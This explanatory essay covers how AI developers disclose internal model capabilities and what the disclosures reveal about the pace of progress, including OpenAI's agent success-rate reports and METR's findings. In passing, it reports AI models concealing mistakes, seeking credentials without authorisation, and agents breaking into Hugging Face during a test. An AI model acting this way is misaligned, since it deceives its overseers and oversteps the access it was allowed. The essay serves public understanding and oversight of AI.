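# How AI developers disclose their most advanced capabilities, and what this shows about the pace of progress

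## What outsiders see of frontier AI, and why developers might show more

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time. A few companies build such models, chiefly OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini, through its laboratory Google DeepMind). These companies also have internal models, which they have trained and may be using but have not released. A developer makes a capability disclosure when it publishes what its most advanced systems, including internal models, can do.

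Until recently, developers made most capability disclosures when they launched products. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing measurements from their internal research, and Anthropic gave METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to some of its internal data. Most of what the public knows about AI and its risks still comes from the companies themselves, as NDTV noted in *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

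### From training to release

A developer first pretrains a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards successful attempts. Outsiders can watch the company buy chips and build data centres but see little else of this stage.

Next, staff use the model internally to write code and run experiments, and they test it for dangerous abilities. The United States government may also have access during this period, since an executive order of June 2026 asked companies to voluntarily give federal officials access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. People outside the government learn little from this arrangement. In September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*,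 the testing framework was still confidential, and neither the administration nor the companies had to publish results or even confirm that a review had taken place.

Most of the public evidence about a model arrives when it is released. The developer publishes its price, its scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) and usually a system card, which describes how the developer tested the model's abilities and risks. Independent testers can then run the model on problems of their own choosing. But system cards sometimes come late or not at all. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recorded that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 weeks before it published safety test results, and that OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1. Prices are only loosely related to what a model can do when money is no constraint. In *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, the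 newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) put a single 36-hour research run inside a laboratory at 31 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), against about 3 million over the same period for a customer who exhausts a $200 monthly plan. These are one writer's illustrative figures, but they suggest that even after release, the public often uses a model with fewer resources than the developer's staff have.

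Outsiders used to see somewhat more of developers' unreleased models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, keeps a table of model scores that includes Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, three language models from DeepMind and Google dating from 2021 and 2022. The table marks all three as unreleased, but Epoch AI could score them because their developers had described them in research papers with test results, as was then normal. Developers have largely stopped doing this. An exception came in April 2026, when Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The scores in the card put the model ahead on 17 of 18 benchmarks, by R&D World's count.

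The clearest dated case of a hidden model comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. Anthropic finished training one model in July 2026, another in August and September, and another in September and October. According to HeadTopics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers*, these dates became public when METR released its findings on 5 November, and Anthropic had still not released any of the three models. Staff were already using the company's most capable internal model, since METR collected their estimates of how much it raised their productivity. The July model was therefore three to four months old before anyone outside the company could take it into account, and even then they knew it only by a code name.

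When a developer doesn't publish the date its staff gained access to a model, outsiders have to infer it. In September 2026 OpenAI released a chart of its researchers' daily spending on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor. Spending climbed steeply from late July. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guessed that this was when employees gained access to GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI released in September. OpenAI says Astra was in training experiments from 20 July. This fits the guess but doesn't confirm it, because a model can be in training for some time before the wider staff can use it.

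### Level, rate and acceleration

A delay of a few months damages some kinds of knowledge more than others. The level is how capable systems are at one date. The rate, or pace, is how fast the level changes. Acceleration is an increase in the rate, so even fast progress is not acceleration if it is steady. An observer needs one measurement to know the level, two to calculate the rate, and at least three to detect acceleration.

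Suppose that a company's best internal model gains 6 points every half year on some scale, then suddenly gains 12, and that the company always releases its models six months after staff start using them:

| | January, year 1 | July, year 1 | January, year 2 | July, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best internal model | 150 | 156 | 162 | 174 |
| Best public model | 144 | 150 | 156 | 162 |

In July of the second year, the staff know that the rate has doubled. An outsider looking at the lower row still sees 6 points per half year and would reasonably report that the rate hasn't changed. Because the delay is fixed, the gap between the rows equals the gain made during the delay, so it has grown from 6 points to 12. Outsiders won't see the new rate until the next release, or later if the company also begins to hold its models back.

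Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thought this argument failed once the internal models were included. He also quoted the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who likewise concluded that the acceleration is visible only when one counts the unreleased models.

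Real measurements are messier than the table, starting with the choice of scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model, combined statistically from many benchmarks. Epoch AI uses all the available results to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model at the same time, so it can place models on the same scale even if they took different tests. A ten-point difference has no everyday meaning by itself, and the index is useful mainly for comparing models and drawing trends.

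On this index, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025, a rate of about 13 points a year. Epoch AI gives a range of 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini 3 Pro alone. The width of that range equals about half a year of progress at the same rate, so a change of pace can go undetected for some time. Over a longer period, Epoch AI did find that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to the end of 2025 as in the two years before, with the break in April 2024. It linked the change to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

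A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. METR estimates it by timing people on a range of tasks, giving the model the same tasks and fitting a curve to the model's success as the tasks get longer. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may need only minutes. The same model has a shorter horizon at an 80% success rate.

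Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in the time horizon in October 2024, smaller and later than the one in its own index. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the top of what METR's existing tasks can measure. Once models reach that limit, the time horizon can no longer show whether progress is steady or speeding up.

### When AI builds AI

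Internal models also matter to the pace of progress because they may be helping to build their successors. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems speeding up the development of later systems. Anthropic uses the term for its full form, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. OpenAI more often writes of progress towards recursive self-improvement, which allows for degrees. Headlines may use the term in either sense, and the difference matters because AI research is already partly automated, but the full form does not yet exist by the companies' own accounts.

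The idea is that a better model helps researchers write code and run experiments faster, so they produce the next model sooner, and that model helps them more. How strong this feedback loop becomes depends on the parts of research that remain slow. The Decoder described three futures that Anthropic had sketched in 2026. In the first, progress flattens or is limited by shortages of energy and chips, which Anthropic thought unlikely. In the second, efficiency keeps rising while humans still set the direction. The third is full recursive self-improvement.

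Anthropic placed itself on the middle path and pointed to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about the limits of speeding up one part of a process. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). When AI does 80% of the work at ten times the speed, the whole job goes about 3.6 times faster, and even infinite speed on that 80% would make it only five times faster. At Anthropic, human review of code had become the slow part. OpenAI gave a similar warning about its own figures in *Research acceleration* (2026), its September report on AI in its research, saying that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of the researchers' time and that computing power is also a constraint.

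The amount of code that AI writes can rise a lot while the pace of research rises only modestly, so an outsider cannot calculate one from the other. Public benchmarks test what a finished model can do. Anthropic conceded that they also cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and measuring that requires evidence from inside the companies.

### The case for disclosure

The argument that developers should publish more predates the measurements of 2026. In October 2024, shortly after California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, the policy analyst Dean W. Ball and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo set out a joint proposal in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They disagreed about the bill, but both were uncertain where AI was heading and worried that insight was becoming concentrated in a few companies. Their first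 proposal was that a company should tell the public when it first observes that a model has reached a major new capability, as defined in the company's own safety plan. It would not have to explain how the model got there, and a government body could make the announcement without naming the company. They also wanted companies to publish the goals they train models to follow and, with redactions where necessary, their reasons for thinking a model safe, and they wanted legal protection for employees who report dangers.

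Their main reason was democratic. The companies all said that society should deliberate about AI policy, and Ball and Kokotajlo replied that people cannot deliberate about systems they do not know exist. Ignorance could lead to harmful laws, or to no law where one was needed. In the extreme case, a company could build an enormously powerful system known only to its own staff and perhaps a few senior officials. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argued in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that if developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society, policymakers can write rules that fit the actual risks. Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal similarly presented disclosure as a way to give policymakers the evidence to decide whether further regulation was necessary.

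Publishing results does not ensure that outsiders notice or understand them. In early 2025, TIME ran an essay about the reception of OpenAI's o3, which had just beaten earlier records on several difficult tests, some by more than ten percentage points. Many mainstream news sites did not mention the model, and leading newspapers were running headlines about a slowdown. The author feared that policymakers would ignore progress they could not see for themselves. But OpenAI had published o3's scores. The problem in this case was who noticed and understood them, and it is not clear that more data of the same kind would have helped.

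Early warning is a more practical reason, and to my reading of the record the stronger one is hard to dispute.

 

People who defend against biological attacks or secure computer networks need time to prepare, so it helps them to hear about a dangerous ability when a developer first notices it, which may be months before release. Transformer argued in 2025 that if a company learns its model can explain new routes to biological weapons, biosecurity experts and officials must hear of it immediately. Wildeford, whom it interviewed, wanted disclosure "closer in time to when the capabilities are noticed". But Anthropic's proposal of the same year would have had companies publish a system card at deployment, which leaves the period of internal use before release uncovered.

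In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, which are meant to protect privacy for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so nobody was in immediate danger. But cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. The group would have started later if Anthropic had waited to disclose the attack until it released the models.

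*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found the existing evidence insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and said that information comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases. It also cautioned that new evidence would be hard to interpret, and that an extreme "intelligence explosion" might be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the rate of acceleration determines how quickly risks grow, and that outsiders struggle to know that rate because most research happens inside the companies.

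The reaction to METR's findings suggests that access changes informed opinion. Mowshowitz reported that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. He was unimpressed by the surprise, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying much the same in public for months. But people discount a company's claims about itself, so an outsider's check can persuade people who doubted the company.

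The newest argument for showing more concerns agreements on the pace of AI development. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development, CBS News reported. "Pacing the Frontier", their statement, which the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduces on his website, says that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A company that agrees to slow down will want to know whether its rivals are doing the same, which requires some common measure.

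Two proposals from late 2026 depend on information that outsiders cannot currently observe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, which requires knowing when internal use begins. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on capability, with proof of safeguards before anyone crosses the next threshold, which requires knowing how capable an unreleased model is. Researchers can also move computing power between models, which complicates matters further. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, most of the freed capacity went to other models.

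By September 2026 the companies were giving many of these reasons themselves. On 6 September, OpenAI wrote that democratic governance of AI requires an informed public debate, and that it hoped to encourage a norm of disclosure and help the field move towards shared standards of measurement. It also said the law should require companies, including OpenAI, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. On 17 September, Anthropic said it wanted to minimise the gap between what the laboratories know and what the public knows, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic flags AI systems' 'self-improvement'*, and to give society "an opportunity to decide how to use this information". It also urged other developers to regularly publish similar figures using a public method, so that people could compare them over time and perhaps across companies, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic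 says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*.

The focus of disclosure had shifted in the meantime. Ball, Kokotajlo and Transformer mostly wanted to know what a given model could do and how dangerous it was. OpenAI now called transparency about specific risks and incidents "necessary, but not sufficient", and both companies offered figures on how AI was changing the research process. These figures are more direct evidence of the pace of progress, but they are much harder to check. Outsiders can rerun a benchmark on a released model but cannot recount the work done in a private laboratory.

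### Suspected motives

Observers have offered less flattering explanations. Most concern the companies' warnings and calls for regulation in general, including the capability disclosures. The evidence for these explanations varies widely.

The simplest explanation is publicity. In *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought that talk of existential risk also drew attention away from present harms such as the military use of AI. Kokotajlo, the co-author of the 2024 proposal, feared that the talk would dissipate the political will to act. These are judgements by informed people, but nobody has produced an internal document to support them. Some of what the companies published was also bad publicity.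 Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported that, in the same week as Anthropic's September figures, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had, among other things, concealed mistakes and sought credentials without authorisation. A company might still expect that admitting small failures would earn it trust on larger matters.

The timing of some disclosures offers some evidence that they are meant to appeal to investors. Anthropic announced a $65 billion funding round on 28 May 2026, confirmed on 1 June that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and then published a warning about the dangers of the technology. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, compared such dates with the weakening of the company's safety commitments, but its author declined to claim that money had caused the change. METR's findings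 came out in the month when Anthropic planned to go public. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors and would help protect the largest companies from smaller rivals.

Timing of this kind is weak evidence. A company that spends most of a year raising money and preparing a listing will publish nearly everything close to some financial event. McCandlish also said that the work with METR had begun earlier in the year, in anticipation of faster progress. And the companies have taken steps that plausibly cost them money. OpenAI paused some training, and Amodei said that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. Still, a claim that a company's models are improving very quickly would appeal to prospective shareholders, whether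 or not anyone intended it to.

The motive with the best evidence is influence over future rules, because the companies seek it openly. In June 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that policy lagged at least a year behind AI, and Anthropic released a legislative proposal on model testing with it. The company later gave a draft bill to a small number of congressional offices. After the draft leaked, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, confirmed that the company had shared it, in a statement that Mowshowitz quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the company's published ideas into legislative language, and he defended common federal standards for, among other things, the public disclosure of testing. Anthropic is therefore helping to write the disclosure rules that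 would apply to it and its competitors.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan from Anthropic's Dario Amodei "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. The charge makes some economic sense, because audits and assessments are fixed costs that weigh less on a big firm. Safety advocates answer that smaller models carry risks too, especially those that anyone can download and modify. Conrad Stosz, who formerly led the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made a different criticism in September. He said that the companies were not asking for more oversight by that agency and preferred to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators. This criticism fitted Anthropic less well by the end of November, when, according to Ya Libnan, Amodei was suggesting mandatory audits and a government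 power to block training or release.

In an exchange that Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei responded to the suspicion of ulterior motives by listing decisions that had hurt Anthropic in some way, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to firms based in China. He granted that a critic could find a selfish reason for every one of them. That is fair, so arguments about motive will probably continue. Self-interest doesn't make a published number false, but it does give a company reason to choose which numbers to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic chose differently in September 2026. OpenAI reported how its researchers used AI agents and how often the agents succeeded, while Anthropic estimated the share of its research that Claude leads.

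## OpenAI's task-by-task reports on AI agents in its research

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published its first measurements of AI agents at work in its own research. On 18 November it published a broader report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Together these are the closest thing to a published capability map, a disclosure that breaks down a system's capabilities by kind of task so that readers can see where it succeeds and fails.

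OpenAI opened its September report by saying that it now had an "automated research intern", a goal it had announced the autumn before. By this it meant a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition includes no minimum success rate and no limit on how much a person may help, so outsiders can learn little from the announcement alone and more from the report's measurements.

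### How OpenAI sorted and judged the work

The measurements come from work that OpenAI's research staff gave to coding agents such as the company's own Codex. OpenAI calls anyone in its research organisation a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its records cover most but not all agent use, because the tools change quickly.

OpenAI sorted the work by kind, using a classification that Epoch AI had written for AI research, inspired by O*NET, an American system for describing occupations. The classification divides research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and engineering plans, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating the findings.

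Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January. Code for research and infrastructure was already the largest category in January and kept growing. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs also rose noticeably. High-level planning remained a tiny share of what the agents wrote. The success rates therefore mostly cover work that a person had already chosen, and they give little evidence about whether an agent could choose its own research programme.

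OpenAI sorted tasks by difficulty, estimating how long each would take a human and grouping them into ranges such as two to four hours. It then used another AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to decide whether each task had succeeded. It excluded tasks if it could find no evidence of how the work turned out or if the outcome remained uncertain. It also dropped any point on its chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

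Leaving out the uncertain cases can change the success rate substantially. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. The published rate would be 40 out of 70, or 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Uncertain outcomes are probably most common where nobody can check the answer quickly. If agents are also worse at that sort of work, the published rate overstates how often they succeed.

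Work that appears successful can also turn out to contain errors. In October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

It is risky to join the figures from the September and November reports into one series. The September charts covered January to July and counted tasks as successes even if a researcher had stepped in to steer the agent. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one such intervention. The headline rates in the November report cover March to October and concern tasks that agents completed on their own. OpenAI had also updated its methodology, as the technology writer Ramez Naam noted in *The Real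 World vs the Graphs*.

OpenAI also widened the scope of the November report. One part covers the inputs to research, mainly the agents. Another covers how researchers turn those inputs into better models, and draws on surveys and interviews of OpenAI's staff. The last part covers outputs, including a gain of 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's own version of the ECI.

### Where the agents succeeded

Agents became much more successful in both of the time ranges that OpenAI highlighted:

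| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. They still failed to finish most tasks in either range without help.

The kind of work mattered more than its length. OpenAI's own summary gives success rates for monitoring training runs, launching them and writing inference code, which is the software that runs a finished model and serves its answers to users. Further rates from the same report appeared in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Put together, they look like this:

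| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The rates for communication, analysis and infrastructure cover August to October. These categories are broad and may include some of the narrower tasks in the table.

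OpenAI calls this uneven pattern a jagged frontier. An agent that can reliably watch a training run usually can't set one up unaided, perhaps because monitoring only requires it to notice and report problems, while launching a run requires it to get many settings right at once. Inference code may be hard for agents because it has to fit into a large existing system and also run fast. OpenAI's rates don't establish these causes, but they make it hard to describe agents as having a single level of ability at "AI research".

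One result, that agents answer most technical questions well, has some support from outside the classifier. In September, OpenAI reported that fewer people were coming to the office hours several teams held to help colleagues with failed experiments, and that one team had stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal channel for technical help had also declined, and as far as the company knew, the questions had not moved to another human-run channel.

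### How much the agents are used

OpenAI measures its researchers' use of agents in dollars, at the list prices an outside customer would pay. It doesn't publish its own costs for that use.

| Daily use per researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

The median roughly quadrupled in about two months. Prices alone can cause part of a change like this, because staff who move to a more expensive model will appear to use agents more even if they generate the same amount of text. Moving to a cheaper model has the opposite effect. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November at list prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, so a researcher who switched to it and changed nothing else would appear to use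 agents a fifth less.

Measuring how long agents run avoids this problem. OpenAI counts eight hours of agent activity as one agent-workday. Before June 2026, the research organisation's agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. In October, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, up from 0.5 in May.

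The August and October figures have different denominators, since calendar days include weekends. If each researcher works five eight-hour days a week, 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day equals about 8 per human workday (5.7 × 7 / 5). By this rough conversion, agents' running time per hour of human work more than doubled in two months.

Much of the growth comes from people running several agents at once. iXBT reported that by mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at their daily peak, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. These counts probably include the subagents that an agent starts to handle parts of its task, as OpenAI's September counts did.

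These figures don't show how many times more research was done. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reported that "output" for the typical research employee had risen 124-fold since December. In context, "output" seems to mean the text that employees' agents generate, and is very unlikely to mean research results. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the science. For example, an agent that watches a training run overnight adds more than a workday to total running time, whether or not anything goes wrong.

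The number of experiments per active experimenter is a somewhat closer measure of real research, and in August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, which would lead researchers to run more experiments even without agents.

OpenAI's September data on computing power also make it possible to estimate how much Astra-class models were using, although outsiders rarely see how a developer divides its computing power between models. On 7 August, the company found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it required staff to run the model only in more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power that went to Astra-class models in the training workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about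 85% of the fall. Together, these percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in those workloads beforehand, a share OpenAI did not state.

### What the researchers said

For the November report, OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. In a separate question about headcount, the median was 40% of the team.

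Someone who would give up 40% of the headcount presumably thinks that six people with agents can do at least as much as ten people without them. If output depended only on headcount, each person would be about 1.7 times as productive with agents (10 / 6). That is a large gain, but far smaller than it would be if 5.7 agent-workdays were equivalent to 5.7 extra colleagues. The question was also hypothetical, so the answers had no effect on anyone's team.

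In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with OpenAI's latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The result is so lopsided that the small sample matters less than how OpenAI chose the 28, since keen users of agents may be more willing to answer questions about them.

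The odd comparison in this poll resembles a definition in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 version, a model meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect, compared with 2024, is roughly that of giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Mowshowitz reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets this threshold, the first model it has released outside the company to do so.

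OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, the pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they named as central, and said models had helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own, but that it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

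Researchers in post-training (the further training after pretraining) and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named, in both models. The change between the two models therefore appeared in only one area of research, and the evidence for it is a few people's accounts of their own work. Researchers can easily misremember who first thought of something in a long conversation, and so give a machine too much credit or too little. These accounts are still a different kind of evidence from the success rates, because they concern the part of research in which OpenAI's usage data contain almost no agent activity.

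The interviewees also complained that agents lacked research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running, and used "AI slop" to describe poor work that someone has to check closely before building on it. TechRadar reported that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took considerable human effort to correct. But agents had cut the time needed to test some experimental tools from several days to one. Most interviewees thought they were still better than agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but one researcher had "no confidence" that this advantage would last.

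Meanwhile, people's own documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area at OpenAI. Some of the increase came from new hires and some from existing staff who changed their focus. Growth picked up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

### Did the agents get better, or did they get easier work?

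Success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautioned that researchers had also changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models and better choices about what to delegate could both have contributed.

A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that agents do only two kinds of work, and that they always succeed on 79% of the easy tasks (the rate for monitoring training runs) and 25% of the hard ones (the rate for inference code). The researchers then notice what agents are good at and send them more of it:

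| | Success rate | Share of tasks before | Share of tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 79% | 30% | 50% |
| Hard tasks | 25% | 70% | 50% |
| **All tasks** | | **41% succeed** | **52% succeed** |

Overall success rises from 41% (0.3 × 79 + 0.7 × 25) to 52% (0.5 × 79 + 0.5 × 25), even though the agents haven't improved at any task. Sorting tasks by how long they take people doesn't remove the problem, because a task that takes a person two to four hours may be easy or hard for an agent.

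The same numbers also suggest that the task mix can't explain the whole rise. No mixture of these two kinds of work gives a success rate below 25%, but the actual rate in March was 23%. For the mix alone to produce roughly the rise that OpenAI saw, researchers would have had to give agents only the hardest work in March and then make the easiest work almost 40% of the total by October, which is hard to believe. This is only a plausibility check, since there are many kinds of task, and their success rates within the two-to-four-hour range may differ from their overall rates.

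A changing mix of tasks can also hide progress. Suppose agents improve from 79% to 85% on easy tasks and from 25% to 35% on hard ones, and researchers respond by cutting the share of easy tasks from 50% to 30%. Overall success falls from 52% to 50%, even though the agents improved at both. This is a realistic possibility at OpenAI, which said in September that its researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often. The true improvement could therefore be smaller or larger than the headline figure.

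The standard remedy is to calculate the success rate for each kind of task in March and October, then weight both months by the same mix of tasks. Any remaining rise can't come from a shift between those kinds of task, but it could still have causes other than better models. For instance, researchers may have learned to write clearer instructions, and OpenAI says that the tools around the models are changing rapidly. These causes matter a great deal to an outsider who wants to use the success rate to track the models' ability, though hardly at all to a company that wants to know how much work it can hand over.

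### Minutes at work and hours on benchmarks

Google DeepMind published a similar chart at the end of September with the release of its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon. The chart covers a single period, so it shows the level in that period but not how fast it is changing.

Naam used data from both companies to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He compared 80% time horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time, and estimated them at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google. He had raised the OpenAI figure above what the company's data gave, to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

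On METR's benchmark, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026. Naam estimated the horizons of later models from their ECI scores, using the rule of thumb that about five extra points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR had tested. His estimates are about nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's workplace horizon, and about six hours, which is 41 times Google's.

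Other estimates and forecasts were higher. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the most powerful models could complete 30- to 40-hour tasks. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, by about this time agents could complete tasks that take people months. Naam added that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or the benchmark trend would predict, so the gap was widening.

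Part of this gap comes from how the two sides measure human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) explains that the people METR timed for its benchmark had relevant expertise. They knew the field but not the particular project. An OpenAI researcher who works on the same code every day may need far less time for the same job. Naam acknowledges this and says that estimates of the difference run as high as tenfold. A tenfold difference would reduce the gaps from 33 and 41 times to about three and four times.

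OpenAI also estimated how long its tasks would take people, whereas METR timed people doing its tasks. If OpenAI's estimates were half the true times, the true horizon would be twice as long.

Failure also means different things in the two settings. A benchmark task has clear instructions and an automatic check, and the people who set it know that it has a solution. A researcher's request may be vague or impossible. Naam's adjustment is meant to cover such cases, and he says that the uncertainty in it doesn't change his main conclusions. He also argues that messy requests are part of real work and that a test without them measures something easier. This is a good objection to using benchmarks to forecast how much work agents will take over, but a weaker objection to using them to compare one model with the next, which requires the same tasks each time.

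The choice of 80% success also has a large effect on the comparison. A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates shows why. METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the success rate, *t* is the human time, and *a* and *b* are constants to fit. Placing OpenAI's two success rates for each month at the middle of their time ranges (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) is enough to fix both constants, and the curve then gives a horizon for any success rate:

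| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Horizon at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The October value at 80% matches Naam's partly by luck, because his figure includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't. Both 80% values lie far outside the range of two to eight hours that the data cover, so they depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A change in the task mix would distort all four numbers.

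Even so, the calculation suggests that Naam's finding of slow growth depends on the success rate he chose. The 80% horizon barely grows in seven months, while the 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. Epoch AI measures a rise in ECI of 14 points a year, which by Naam's rule of thumb implies that horizons on benchmarks double about every four months. At 50% success, workplace horizons may therefore be growing almost as fast as those on benchmarks, though from a much lower level. On this estimate, the agents' reliability on short tasks has hardly improved.

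Which success rate matters more depends on how long results take to check and how much damage a mistake could do. If a researcher can quickly tell whether a result is good, an agent that succeeds 46% of the time is already useful, since two independent attempts would produce at least one success 71% of the time (1 − 0.54²). The actual figure would be lower, because an agent that misunderstands a task once will often misunderstand it again. If checking takes as long as doing the work, or if an unnoticed mistake could ruin an expensive training run, even an 80% success rate is too low.

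Naam's comparison is therefore evidence against treating hours on a benchmark as hours of unattended work in a laboratory. The benchmark charts may still be accurate for the tasks they cover, as Naam himself allows. Agents that can work only briefly before needing help could also still speed up research, because they can save people a lot of time.

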